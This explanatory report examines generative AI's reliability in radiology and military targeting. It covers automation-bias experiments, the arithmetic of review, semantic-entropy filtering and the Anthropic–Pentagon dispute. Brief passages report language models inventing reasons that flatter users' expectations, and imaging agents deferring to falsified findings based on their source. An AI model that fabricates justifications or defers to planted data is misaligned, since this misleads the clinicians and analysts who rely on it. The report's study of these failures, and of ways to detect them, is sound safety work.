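A single score would be easier to present in a briefing but could hide a serious weakness. If a tool scores 9 for its software, 8 for its data and 2 for its use by tired staff, the average is above 6, even though the staff may let most of its mistakes through. Reporting the lowest score would be safer, but only if someone independent assigns the scores, because a programme manager who needs level 7 to get funding has an incentive to inflate them.

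## Can human review or the model's own uncertainty catch the errors?

Hospitals and armed forces rely on people to catch the software's mistakes before anyone acts on them. But a reviewer who reads images very well alone may still miss many of them, because seeing the software's answer changes how people look at an image.

### The arithmetic of review

Suppose that a model misses 10% of collapsed lungs and that a radiologist working alone also misses 10%. If their errors are independent, only 1% of collapses get past both. But the radiologist has seen a draft that calls the lungs clear. If the radiologist accepts 60% of the drafts that leave out a collapse, 6% get through:

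share missed by both = share the model misses × share of those misses that the reviewer accepts

That is still better than the 10% the radiologist would miss alone. But if the model missed 30% of collapses, a radiologist who reviewed its drafts the same way would miss 18%, and the hospital would do better without the drafts. Reviewers can also delete correct findings. If the radiologist wrongly removes 5% of the collapses that the first model reported, the total share missed rises from 6% to 10.5%.

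People may also review a more accurate model's output less carefully. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review which found that people made more automation bias errors with software that was always highly accurate than with software whose accuracy varied. If a better model missed 5% of collapses instead of 10%, but the radiologist accepted 80% of its misses, 4% of collapses would go undetected. Halving the model's errors would then cut the final errors by only a third, from 6% to 4%.

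### Radiologists who receive wrong advice

Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists believed a new AI product had suggested a rating for each image, but the researchers had simulated the suggestions. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

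The review *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the results by experience. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. The figures were 81.3% and 24.8% for moderately experienced radiologists, and 82.3% and 45.5% for very experienced ones. Even the very experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. Because the comparison is with correct suggestions rather than no suggestions, part of the gap reflects the help that correct suggestions gave.

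A study published in *Radiology* in July 2026 compared radiologists with and without AI help. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports that the study used 60 mammograms, including 14 with an AI miss and 14 with an AI false alarm. When the AI missed the cancer, median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39%, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. In the formula, this means that the typical radiologist accepted 61% of the AI's misses but would have missed only 29% of the same cancers alone. Eye tracking showed that radiologists looked at these cases less often and for less time, so part of the problem is that people search less when the software has found nothing.

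False alarms seem easier for experts to resist. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* tested nine readers on 20 brain scans with a detector for aneurysms (bulges in an artery). When the detector raised a false alarm, the share of readings that called the scan unremarkable fell from 63.3% to 23.3% among inexperienced readers but stayed at 63.3% among very experienced ones. Each percentage comes from only 30 readings, but the pattern is plausible because an expert can examine the spot that the alarm marks.

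None of these three experiments used generative output. Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) came closer in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*. They had ChatGPT-4 Turbo write 15 fictional breast cases, each with an estimated cancer risk, and two radiologists checked them. Each case also had a second version with a deliberately wrong estimate, 33 to 80 percentage points away from the first. Twenty trainee radiologists each saw one version of every case and chose what to do next.

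Trainees in their first three years chose correctly in 77.3% of cases when the estimate was right and 45.3% when it was wrong. For cancers, their score fell from 92% to 48%. The scores of trainees in their last two years hardly changed (90.7% and 89.3%). The junior trainees had less confidence in the wrong estimates (a median rating of 3 out of 5, compared with 4 for the right ones), but they often followed them anyway.

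The senior trainees' resistance may not carry over to draft reports. Their cases were entirely in words, so a trainee could see that a low risk estimate contradicted the description of a suspicious lump, but a draft that leaves out a collapsed lung contains no such contradiction. *Augmentation or erosion?* also notes that none of the studies it identified directly tested whether fluent, confident text worsens automation bias.

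### Radiologists who edit AI drafts

In *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting* (2024), a pilot study, three radiologists wrote reports from either a standard template or a draft. GPT-4 wrote the drafts to imitate the output of a reporting system, and the researchers put one to three errors into half of them. Average reporting time was 24% shorter with the drafts, falling from 573 to 435 seconds. Planting errors is a good design because the researchers know exactly what the reviewer should catch, but three radiologists are too few to reliably estimate how often radiologists at other hospitals would accept errors in a draft.

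Another study followed five radiologists as they got used to drafts from a generative model. They read 756 chest X-rays in seven batches, according to Radiology Business' *Radiologists see significant reduction in reading times with AI-generated reports*. A summary of the study, *Radiologist Interaction with Artificial Intelligence-Generated Preliminary Reports*, says that reading time fell from 25.8 to 19.3 seconds per image and that the share of drafts approved without changes rose from 54.6% to 60.2%.

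If the batches were equally difficult and the model stayed the same, the radiologists must have become more willing to accept its drafts. They may have stopped making harmless changes to the wording or stopped checking as carefully. Including known errors in every batch would distinguish these explanations, because radiologists would accept more of the wrong drafts only if they were checking less carefully. The researchers also want to know how growing confidence in AI affects radiologists' decisions.

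### Identifying aircraft with AI advice

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on a simple military task, deciding from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own country or an enemy. After five practice rounds, participants judged ten partly hidden aircraft, with only seven or ten seconds to look at each. In most rounds they then received a suggestion, which was randomly right or wrong, and could change their answer. The researchers attributed the suggestion to either a human analyst or an AI algorithm, but it came from neither, and no generative model was involved.

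Participants changed their answer 23% of the time. The chance of changing it after AI advice was about 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those with a moderate amount and 16% for those with the most. A short introductory course could therefore make staff more willing to follow AI without making them better at judging it. Changing an answer was not always a mistake, because the advice was often right.

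Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, where the picture showed enough to work out the answer, the cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%. These are percentages of all trials, including those in which the AI's advice was right. For trials with wrong advice only, the rates estimated with the paper's statistical model are 8.3% for the cadets and 18.2% for the public.

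The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores and knowledge of AI, which is encouraging for military training. But the cadets volunteered, and they took the test three years after the public did, so the study can't show that training was the cause.

The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, which it calls algorithm aversion. This figure is probably too high. The cadets' 516 trials roughly match the total number of their easier rounds with AI advice (236 × 5 × 4/9 ≈ 524), so the count seems to include people who had already given the right answer and had no reason to switch. Rejecting correct advice can still be deadly. According to Kahn and colleagues, the combat system of the USS Vincennes correctly identified Iran Air Flight 655 as a civilian airliner in 1988, but the crew rejected that identification and shot the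 plane down.

The experiment could not measure failures to act when software gives no warning. These failures matter for target lists because some staff expected Maven to flag outdated records before the strike on the school in Minab.

### What makes a review effective

Reviewers need time to search for what the software left out. In Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, people changed their answer after AI advice about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds. Those rounds gave them less time and hid the aircraft better, so the two effects can't be separated, but targeting staff working at the pace the army wants may face both. In radiology, AI drafts saved radiologists at Northwestern an average of 29 seconds per report, so a fresh 30-second search of every image would cancel the saving.

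Time helps only if the reviewer has independent evidence to check, and the Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado had none. Kahn and colleagues cite research finding that the best designs encourage users to verify the output themselves, and that explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust. Getting independent evidence may require another drone flight or, for a patient, a CT scan that exposes them to more radiation.

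Warnings alone are less dependable. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes research in which clinicians followed wrong advice on chest X-rays even after learning that the system was unreliable. The West Point cadets did respond to such information, changing their answers in 8.5% of trials when the adviser, human or AI, had supposedly been tested extensively, and in 4.6% when testing was still under way. Dratsch suggested to Medical Xpress (2023) that developers show the probability of each output, teach users how the system reasons and make sure users feel accountable for their decisions.

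People who are accountable also need the authority to refuse. None of these experiments varied that authority, so the case for it depends on reasoning and evidence from accidents. The training of Patriot crews in 2003, for example, made holding fire the harder choice. Kahn and colleagues warn that procedures can instruct soldiers to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. In that situation, training individuals to be sceptical would achieve little. A hospital can protect refusal by letting radiologists discard a draft without justifying it or falling behind a quota. Protecting refusal causes some delay and means that people will reject some correct findings.

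A reviewer's judgement should be more independent of the AI's if the reviewer reads the image before seeing the AI's answer. Participants in both aircraft experiments did this, and wrong advice swayed far fewer of them than in the mammography study by Dratsch and colleagues. But choosing between two answers in an online survey is very different from rating a mammogram, so the order may explain little of the gap.

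People who read an image before seeing the AI's output can still defer to it. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, a 2026 study, trainees reassessed mammograms after seeing AI output. They changed some ratings because the AI output showed something they had overlooked, and others because they trusted the AI more than their own first judgement. When only their confidence changed, the main reason was trust in the AI.

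Reading the image before opening a draft report also gives up much of the time saving, because the draft then saves only typing. A quicker method would have the radiologist answer a few questions about urgent findings, such as "Is there a collapsed lung?", before opening the draft. Software could then flag any disagreement between the answers and the draft.

A hospital can measure whether its reviews work by planting errors in draft reports and intercepting the reports before they reach a patient's file. If radiologists accept 60 of 100 drafts with a planted omission, the 95% confidence interval for the acceptance rate is about 50 to 70%. The planted errors have to resemble the model's real ones, since radiologists will catch an obvious mistake more often than the omission of a faint line at the top of a lung.

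### How semantic entropy works

Software can also screen for unreliable answers before a person sees them. With abstention, the system gives no answer when its uncertainty exceeds a set limit and passes the case to a person instead. One way to estimate this uncertainty is semantic entropy, which measures how much a model's answers differ in meaning when it is given the same question several times.

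The software first asks the question repeatedly, with enough randomness for the answers to vary. It then groups the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, so "small pneumothorax" and "a little air around the lung" would form one group and "normal lungs" another. If pᵢ is the share of answers in group i, the entropy is:

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Suppose that a model describes the main finding on an X-ray ten times. Seven answers mean "normal lungs", two mean "small collapsed lung" and one means "pneumonia". Then:

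H = −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80

The entropy ranges from 0, when all ten answers have the same meaning, to ln 10, or about 2.30, when all ten differ in meaning. With a limit of 0.5, the system would withhold its answer and send this X-ray to a radiologist. If the patient does have a small collapse, that referral is valuable because a single run would have reported normal lungs seven times out of ten.

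### A test on 706 radiology questions

*Hallucination filtering in radiology vision-language models using discrete semantic entropy* (Wienholt, Caselitz and colleagues, 2026) tested this method on OpenAI's general vision-language models GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. The test used 500 questions from VQA-Med 2019, a public benchmark, and 206 images to diagnose from a German university hospital. Each model answered every question 15 times for the entropy calculation, and once more with little randomness to measure its normal accuracy. A trained medical student checked the answers, and two senior radiologists decided the doubtful ones.

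The researchers rejected questions with an entropy above 0.6 or, more strictly, above 0.3. They used base-10 logarithms, which give smaller values than natural logarithms. On their scale, the 7-2-1 split scores about 0.35 instead of 0.80, and the highest possible score for 15 answers is 1.18.

| Questions and model | Accuracy on all questions | Limit 0.6: accuracy (share rejected) | Limit 0.3: accuracy (share rejected) |
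|---|---|---|---|
| VQA-Med, GPT-4o | 59.0% | 72.2% (22%) | 79.0% (39%) |
| VQA-Med, GPT-4.1 | 63.2% | 69.4% (11%) | 76.1% (25%) |
| Hospital images, GPT-4o | 34.0% | 43.0% (48%) | 48.3% (86%) |
| Hospital images, GPT-4.1 | 34.5% | 38.0% (13%) | 45.2% (39%) |
| All 706, GPT-4o | 51.7% | 65.9% (29%) | 76.3% (53%) |
| All 706, GPT-4.1 | 54.8% | 60.4% (11%) | 68.3% (29%) |

Two of the combined figures differ from the published ones. The paper reports 62.9% for GPT-4o at the looser limit and 63.8% for GPT-4.1 at the stricter one, but its results for the separate datasets and its stated gains imply 65.9% and 68.3%, respectively.

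At the stricter limit, the filter removed about 77% of GPT-4o's wrong answers and 30% of its right ones. All the gains were statistically significant except the one for GPT-4o on the hospital images, where only 29 answers were left.

The results are much worse for the questions that matter most here, which ask what is abnormal in the image. They are one of four kinds of question in VQA-Med, with 125 of each. The other three ask about the type of scan, the viewing plane or the organ, which a radiologist already knows. GPT-4o answered 13.6% of the abnormality questions correctly. The stricter limit left 11 of its 125 answers, of which 4 were correct. The same limit left 31 of GPT-4.1's answers, but only 3 were correct, so its accuracy fell from 12.8% to 9.7%.

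The high overall scores are therefore partly due to a change in the mix of questions. Even if GPT-4o's accuracy on each kind of question had stayed the same, answering fewer abnormality questions would have raised its VQA-Med score from 59% to about 73%. This increase is about two thirds of the 20-point gain. The researchers describe the study as a proof of concept and do not claim to have found limits that hospitals could use for detecting abnormalities.

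The filter roughly doubles the waiting time, from three seconds to six, if the software runs its requests in parallel. It costs about $0.72 per question, mostly because the model has to compare every answer with every other. A hospital that checked each of 500 X-rays a week for ten urgent findings would pay about $3,600 a week, plus staff time for the rejected cases.

Wienholt and colleagues also ask whether people will trust the remaining answers too much. Suppose that a model misses 10% of collapses, and a filter sends half of those misses to a radiologist, who reads the images without a draft and misses one in ten. If the radiologist accepts 60% of the other misses, 3.5% of collapses get through, compared with 6% without the filter. But if the radiologist is reassured by the lack of a warning and accepts 90%, the total rises to 5%, which removes most of the filter's benefit.

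### When the model is consistently wrong

Entropy measures whether answers agree, not whether they are correct. A model that gives the same wrong answer 15 times has an entropy of zero, so no entropy limit will reject it. In one example from Wienholt and colleagues, GPT-4o wrongly answered "Noncontrast MRI" with an entropy of 0.0.

Many missed findings are probably consistent errors. If the two models that missed every collapsed lung in Kale and Bajwa's test also answered "no" each time someone repeated the question, their semantic entropy would have been low, and all of these errors would have been rated as certain. Wrong input can also cause consistent errors. If an outdated database entry lists a school as a military site, a language model that reads it can repeat the mistake in all ten of its answers.

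The grouping step can also fail, since the same model sorts the answers by meaning. If it groups "small" and "large" collapses together, the entropy will be too low. A full report has many claims that can vary separately, so software would have to calculate the entropy for each important finding instead of for the whole report.

### Other ways to detect an unreliable answer

The simplest alternative is to ask the model how confident it is. This takes one request instead of 15, but the number is useful only if it matches the model's real accuracy. Qwen2.5-VL put a very high probability on its answers in Kale and Bajwa's test, although half were wrong. A hospital can correct for overconfidence by checking how often answers with a stated confidence of 90% are right in its own cases. If 60% of them are right, staff should read "90%" as 60%. This correction may fail after a distribution shift,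 because accuracy can fall while the stated confidence stays high, as with the Air Force's experimental targeting model.

Conformal prediction uses past cases with known answers to set a limit with a guaranteed maximum error rate. Suppose a hospital has 99 X-rays with a confirmed collapse, and software uses the model's output to score each one, with higher scores indicating a more likely collapse. The hospital sets the limit at the tenth-lowest score. A new collapse then has at least a 90% chance of reaching the limit, and a radiologist checks every X-ray that does. The guarantee holds however poor the model is, but with a poor model, radiologists will have to check far more healthy patients' X-rays.

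The hospital has to set this limit for collapses alone. Because collapses are rare, a system that never reports one could still meet a guarantee of high accuracy across all X-rays.

The guarantee also assumes that new cases come from the same mix as the old ones. If the 99 X-rays showed upright patients and the new ones come from intensive care, real collapses may score lower and more than 10% may fall below the limit, with no warning. Statisticians can reweight the old cases if they know how the mix has changed, but an army can't do this for a camouflage net it has never seen.

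A separate narrow detector can catch errors that the language model makes consistently, because it analyses the image without using the draft. The formula for human review also applies. If the draft misses 10% of collapses and the detector misses 20% of those, 2% get past both. The share is higher if both tend to miss the same faint collapses. The detector also adds work, because most alarms for a rare condition are false. At one minute each, checking 500 false alarms would take a radiologist more than eight hours.

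A second language model is a weaker check if it tends to make the same errors as the first. Salehi and colleagues report that systems in which several models with different roles check one another's work have improved accuracy in some studies, but most of those studies used simple cases and few were clinical trials. Their review also cites a test in which access to reference documents cut a model's hallucinations from 8% to 0% when it gave advice on contrast agents, the substances that make organs show up on scans. Reference documents can correct that kind of advice, but they can't show whether a particular patient's lung has collapsed.

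Software that checks another model's work may defer to others, as people do. In *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026), researchers gave false findings to medical imaging agents, AI systems that carry out several steps on their own, after the agents had stated a position. The agents' deference depended on the supposed source of the finding, although the researchers had expected the source to make no difference. A second model should therefore give its answer before it sees the first model's.

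Cross-checking can help staff notice a distribution shift. If the detector and the vision-language model learned from different images, new conditions may affect them differently and cause a sudden rise in disagreements. Semantic entropy may also rise on unfamiliar images, but it can stay low if a model defaults to "no", as some did when Lotfinia and colleagues gave them random noise. In snow or under netting, the detector and the vision-language model might both miss a threat, and staff could mistake their agreement for confirmation that the field is empty.

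In Maven, a reviewer who compares the language model's summary with the detectors' output can find a launcher that the summary left out, but not one that the detectors missed. To find launchers the detectors missed, someone has to search a sample of the original images without seeing the summary or the detectors' output.

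## Should generative AI be used for these tasks now?

No combination of these checks catches every error, so hospitals and armed forces have to decide whether to use generative AI before better checks exist. Some researchers want to keep it out of any decision that could kill someone. Others would allow it for limited tasks if a responsible person reviews the output. Pentagon leaders, and some doctors with more scans than they can read, would rather introduce it quickly and fix problems as they appear.

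### Keeping it out of decisions that can kill

In the 2025 position paper *Prohibiting Generative AI in any Form of Weapon Control*, Cummings calls generative AI "inherently unreliable" and wants governments to ban it from controlling, directing or guiding any weapon. Cummings, an engineer at George Mason University, has ties to the defence industry. The US Navy's research office helped to fund the paper, and she was advising a Palantir committee on privacy at the time.

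Cummings bases her argument on how machines handle uncertainty. A drone can already keep its balance and follow rules, such as a planned route, but it is much worse at making a new plan when no rule fits or judging an uncertain situation. In 1991 the United States bombed an Iraqi plant with an English sign identifying it as a baby milk factory. US officials said that the sign was a ruse and that the plant was a biological weapons facility, and people still dispute this. A commander facing such a target has to consider whether the enemy is lying and whether the plant has changed its use. A model that invents facts makes this harder. Cummings doubts that human supervisors would help, because false information overwhelms people under time pressure until they follow the machine. She would therefore exclude generative AI from weapons, even as an assistant.

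She extends the ban to every safety-critical system, which she defines as one that can directly or indirectly injure or kill someone. Software that drafts X-ray reports fits that definition, even if a radiologist checks each draft.

Some of her evidence is out of date. She cites tests in which GPT-4, a model from 2023, with little human help, planned successfully in about 12% of attempts. Newer models are much better, at least on difficult radiology cases. Hallucination rates also depend on the test. In one study she cites, a model with access to source documents had a rate of 27.6% when it summarised news, while GPT-4o had a rate of 1.5% on the summary test cited in HalluLens.

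However, Cummings accepts that nobody can eliminate hallucinations, and her argument doesn't depend on a particular error rate. She would lift the ban once researchers can predict when hallucinations are likely and developers have realistic places to test. If shadows made self-driving cars detect false objects in tunnels, for example, engineers could fit brighter headlights. By this standard, an army could use a model that fails in snow as long as the weather is clear, but it couldn't use one that fails less often for no known reason.

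Nobody can predict which collapsed lung a tired radiologist will miss, but hospitals can measure how often such misses happen. A measured error rate stays valid much longer in a hospital than against an enemy who adapts, so the case for excluding generative AI is stronger for detecting military threats than for reading X-rays.

Much of Cummings's evidence comes from self-driving cars, which use neural networks that aren't necessarily generative. In March 2023 a Cruise self-driving car drove into the back of an articulated bus in San Francisco. Its sensors had detected the bus, but its software had filtered out the rear half. In US federal data, missed objects account for about 10% of crashes, and false detections, which make cars brake for nothing, account for about twice as many. These failures suggest that the problem affects learned vision systems in general. A ban on generative AI alone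 would leave in place Maven's narrow detectors, which make the same kind of errors.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, calls large language models "highly inaccurate" for safety-critical work that requires precision. She also doubts that a person can sift through the thousands of data points behind an output to see whether it is wrong. This doubt is a strong objection to using a model to summarise a day of satellite detections, but a weaker one to using it on a chest X-ray, because the radiologist can look at the whole image.

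Khlaaf and West add that nobody can verify many of the companies' safety claims. Some companies promise that a model will not cause "large-scale catastrophe" without defining the term or setting a numerical limit, so no test could prove them wrong. Companies also keep secret how the model works, and militaries don't disclose how it performs in use. Independent auditors could answer this objection by publishing a miss rate for one task. That would not answer another of their objections, that a model trained for general tasks can fail in more ways than one built for a single military purpose. This is a reason to prefer purpose-built models, but not to exclude all generative models.

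### Limited tasks and a responsible person

Probasco and colleagues see "nothing inherently inappropriate" in using language models to support military decisions, as long as the models have been tested for a defined set of tasks. Most of their conditions concern people. Operators would study the tool, practise with it and, if it supports lethal decisions, pass an exam. Commanders would keep recertifying whole units as conditions change, and would withdraw the tool where it no longer works. Many units already have a weapons safety officer, and each would also have an AI safety officer, who would record errors and share them with developers.

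They also want tools to present evidence rather than verdicts. Instead of a 90% chance of an uprising, a system could report that unrest followed in 90% of past cases with the same indicators. For a launcher, the equivalent might be "analysts confirmed 4 of the last 50 detections like this one". An analyst would then know how much checking is still necessary.

Boulanin is more pessimistic about weapons. In April 2025 he judged that the risks of putting generative AI into them appeared to outweigh the benefits, and he thought there was a reasonable case for a pause until evaluators had proper methods for measuring reliability. But he rejected a pause because the United States, China and Russia would not want one and would not trust each other to keep it. He instead recommended limiting the types of target a weapon may attack and how long and where it may operate. He also recommended that armed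 forces validate the system again after every significant update, and that they not use a weapon whose effects they cannot anticipate and control.

Boulanin's objection to a pause is political, so it is not evidence that limited use is safe. A rival's adoption of a technology also does not show that the technology works. Boulanin himself gives the example of the Soviet Union, which deployed satellites to show that it had them, knowing they would often fail.

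In medicine, some of the best evidence for limited use comes from a Northwestern study in which AI-drafted reports saved radiologists time with no measurable loss of accuracy. However, the study was too small to rule out rare, dangerous errors.

### When support becomes the decision

A tool's role can change in practice while its official role stays the same. Probasco and colleagues cite reports about Lavender and Gospel, two Israeli targeting systems. Before October 2023, staff used them as an aid, with extensive oversight. Afterwards, according to one person quoted in the reports, "We didn't go through them one by one". The organisation's policy caused this change, rather than the software.

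A high acceptance rate does not by itself show that this has happened, because people should accept suggestions that are right. It has to be compared with the tool's accuracy. If a share *r* of suggestions is right and people accept a share *A* of them all, the share of wrong suggestions that they accept is at least:

(A − r) / (1 − r)

Suppose that a tool is right 95% of the time and that analysts accept 99% of its suggestions. Even if they accept every correct suggestion, they must also accept four of every five wrong ones to reach that rate. If the tool were right 99% of the time, analysts could reach the same rate by accepting every correct suggestion and rejecting every wrong one. An army that doesn't know its tool's accuracy can't tell from the acceptance rate which situation it is in. If people approve wrong suggestions about as often as right ones, the tool is in effect making the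 decisions, even when a person signs the order.

Asking the model to explain its answers may make matters worse. Probasco and colleagues cite studies in which language models made up reasons that fitted the user's expectations, and others in which explanations made people more likely to accept wrong recommendations. Claude reportedly drafted a legal justification for each strike on Iran. Such a justification could help a lawyer who checks it against the evidence, but a hurried lawyer might find it convincing enough to skip the check.

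### Fielding quickly and learning in use

In his January strategy, Defense Secretary Hegseth treats moving too slowly as a greater risk than imperfect AI. Elbaum and Panter, whom Cummings quotes as opponents of her view, go further and would "let [AI] function without excessive human intervention when the shooting starts". They think human control is often "more nominal than real" already. If they are right, slow human checks lead to deaths and add little safety.

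Cummings also gives the best technical argument for early use. Developers did not know how common false braking was until self-driving cars were on public roads, and she thinks developers probably cannot perfect such systems in simulation alone. A country under attack has a further reason to hurry. Boulanin notes that Ukraine relaxed its certification of new systems after the war began and encouraged start-ups to offer AI that soldiers could use quickly.

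Doctors can make a similar case for using AI on scans that nobody reads in time. Suppose a clinic has no radiologist and its doctors recognise 40 of 100 collapsed lungs from symptoms alone. A model that finds 70 would bring the total to 82 if its misses were independent of the doctors' and they kept examining patients as carefully as before. If they trusted every all-clear from the model, the total would still be 70. But if the model found only 30, doctors who trusted its all-clears would find 10 fewer than without it. A shortage of radiologists therefore justifies a mediocre model only if staff keep looking for what it misses.

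Fielding AI quickly leads to learning only if its failures become visible. A self-driving car crash leaves damage, a time and sensor records, and US rules require the company to report it. A missed launcher usually leaves no such evidence. After a wrong strike, the people who know most about the building are often dead or on the enemy's side. The Pentagon had still not published its findings on the school in Minab almost nine months later, so the analysts and developers who could learn from them may not have seen them.

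An armed force that wants to learn while using the tool would need a way to find its own errors from the first day. It could, for example, send recent images of every struck site to analysts who had not worked on the target. It should also decide in advance how many failures would make it withdraw the tool, because commanders who rely on it will find reasons to continue. Outside pressure may help. A Senate bill would cover incident reporting by the Pentagon's large AI suppliers, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*.

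Even with good feedback, someone must bear the risk in the meantime. Cummings points out that US state agencies decided to let the public bear the risk of experimental cars, but she rejects the same reasoning for weapons. Unlike San Francisco residents, who can at least complain to their representatives, civilians near a target have no say in another country's experiment.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

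In 2026 a dispute over who may set limits on military AI reached the courts. The Vanguard USA, citing an Anthropic court filing, reports that the Pentagon began using Claude in March 2025 under a special policy for government users, and in September 2025 insisted on having the model for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it agreed to drop every restriction except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

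Of Anthropic's restrictions on fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance, only the one on weapons is mainly about reliability. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that today's leading systems are "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". He did not rule out such weapons permanently, and wrote that they might prove critical for national defence. He said that Anthropic had offered to help make the systems more reliable, but that the Pentagon had not accepted. He objects to mass domestic surveillance on the grounds that it threatens democratic values and that the law has not caught up with AI. These objections would apply even to a model that never made a mistake. Fortune's *Dario Amodei says he cannot in good conscience bow to Pentagon’s demands* (2026) quotes the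 company as saying that the Pentagon's new contract language "made virtually no progress" on either point.

The Pentagon holds that a supplier may not decide how the military lawfully uses a product. Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* (2026), a legal summary, describes this position as a refusal to let private vendors dictate operational uses. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, repeated the complaint on CNBC on 20 November. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes him as saying that Anthropic's terms forbid "battlefield management applications" and weapons development. Those restrictions are much broader than the two exceptions Anthropic describes, and Amodei listed operational planning among the military's existing uses of Claude. In the quoted remarks, Michael objected to the company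 having a say in how the military uses its product, but did not claim that Claude would be reliable in an autonomous weapon.

In March the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. This barred defence contractors from using Claude in their work for the department. MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* reports that on 27 August Judge Rita Lin struck down one of the two designations as retaliation for the company's criticism. She held that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier, but found Claude "no riskier to the national security" than other models whose inner workings are opaque.

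On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation 2–1. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority held that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic might change Claude's design to stop it doing work the Pentagon considered authorised. Neither ruling depended on how often Claude would misidentify a target. But the fear is also relevant to testing, because a model that refuses a task mid-operation has failed its user, whatever the reason.

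Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government opposed this on 18 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018. No decision was public as of 20 November, so the designation remains in force. Michael said that day that the Pentagon does not use Claude for "war activities".

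Both sides have a reasonable claim to set limits. A manufacturer knows its product's weaknesses and may refuse to sell it for a use it considers unsafe. A government, unlike a company, answers to voters. Khlaaf and West, writing before the dispute, follow the engineer Chauncey Starr in arguing that technologists should measure the risk and democratic institutions should decide how much of it to accept. By that rule, Anthropic would publish error rates to support its claim about autonomous weapons, and Congress would set the limit. Neither Amodei's statement nor Michael's quoted remarks give an error rate.

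Anthropic's restriction is also narrower than the publicity suggests. It would still allow a model to rank a thousand targets for a person to approve, so it permits limited use under human review rather than excluding AI. If the person approves nearly everything, a partly autonomous weapon differs very little from a fully autonomous one.

### What divides the positions

| Question | Keep it out | Limited tasks with review | Field quickly |
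|---|---|---|---|
| What is the model compared with? | A fixed limit on failures | The same staff without the tool | Current practice, including scans nobody reads |
| How harmful is delay? | Less harmful than unpredictable errors | Depends on the task | More harmful than early errors |
| Does human review work? | Rarely under time pressure | Yes, with training and time | Well enough, or it matters less than speed |
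| Who must prove what? | Developers must prove safety before any use | Users must prove it for each task | Critics must show that harm exceeds benefit |

People can agree on a model's error rate and still disagree about what to compare it with. A model may miss too many collapsed lungs to meet a fixed limit but still be far better than leaving a scan unread over the weekend.

Military tradition favours acting early. Probasco and colleagues cite General Colin Powell's rule that a commander should decide with between 40 and 70% of the information, because waiting for more often means deciding too late. But a commander can follow this rule only by knowing roughly how much information is missing, which is harder to judge when a tool's miss rate is unknown.

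Khlaaf, Elbaum and Panter all believe that human control is often weak. Khlaaf therefore wants to keep unreliable models out of critical decisions, while Elbaum and Panter want less human intervention. Better evidence could narrow this disagreement, because the published experiments on automation bias tested radiologists, cadets and members of the public, not targeting staff who work with a language model. If such staff caught most planted errors at wartime speed, the case for limited use would be much stronger. If they caught few, supporters of limited use would have to accept slower decisions or stop claiming that a human makes them.

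The burden of proof matters most when evidence is scarce. Suppose an army will accept a miss rate of up to 5%, and a new model misses 3 of 100 launchers in a test. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.6% to 8.5%. Someone who requires proof that the model is safe will reject it because its true miss rate could be 8%, while someone who would use it unless it is proven dangerous will field it because the best estimate is 3%. If the model missed 15 of 500 launchers, the upper end of the interval would fall just below 5% and both could accept it, but few armies have 500 independent images of an enemy's launchers.
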